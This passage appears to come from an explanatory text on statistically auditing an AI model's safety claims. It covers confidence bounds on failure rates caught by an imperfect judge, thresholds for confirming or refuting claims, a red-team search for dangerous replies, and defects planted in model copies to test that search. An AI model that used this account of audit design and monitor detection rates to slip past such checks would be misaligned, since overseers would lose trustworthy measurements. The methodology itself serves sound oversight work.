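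| Error allowance | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| Expiry | Covers September only. A new version or a new group of users needs a new sample | Ends with any change to the model, system prompt, filters, tools or settings. New attacks call for a new search |

The bound for Claim A combines two limits, each of which could be wrong by chance. The auditor allows a 1 percent chance of error in the lower limit on the judge's detection rate, which is 69 percent. The auditor allows another 4 percent for the upper limit on the rate of failures that the judge catches, which is 0.54 in 10,000, based on nine confirmed failures in the sample. Dividing 0.54 by 0.69 gives a bound of 0.78 failures in 10,000.

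The two allowances add up to 5 percent because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the errors' separate chances, even if the errors are related. Claim B's lower bound adds another 1 percent, so the chance that any of the opinion's statistical statements is wrong is at most 6 percent.

That 6 percent does not include errors in the assumptions, but the auditor can sometimes show how large those errors could be without changing the verdict. Claim A's bound has enough margin that the verdict would stand even if 6,000 conversations were missing from September's 300 million and all of them contained failures. If 60,000 were missing, the verdict would have to change to undecided.

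Twelve or fewer confirmed failures would confirm Claim A, 13 to 39 would leave it undecided, and 40 or more would refute it at 95 percent confidence. Failures the judge misses don't weaken a refutation, because they can only mean that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

Finding 100 dangerous replies out of 4,000 would have refuted Claim B. The actual count was 24, which would leave the verdict undecided even if the search team had found all 29 defects that the auditor planted in other copies of the model, though the opinion should report that result.

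The chance of a false confirmation also grows with repeated testing. To keep the chance of any false confirmation at 5 percent over twelve monthly tests of Claim A, the auditor can allow only about a 0.4 percent chance in each test. With a perfect judge and no failures, that takes about 54,800 conversations a month instead of 29,956.
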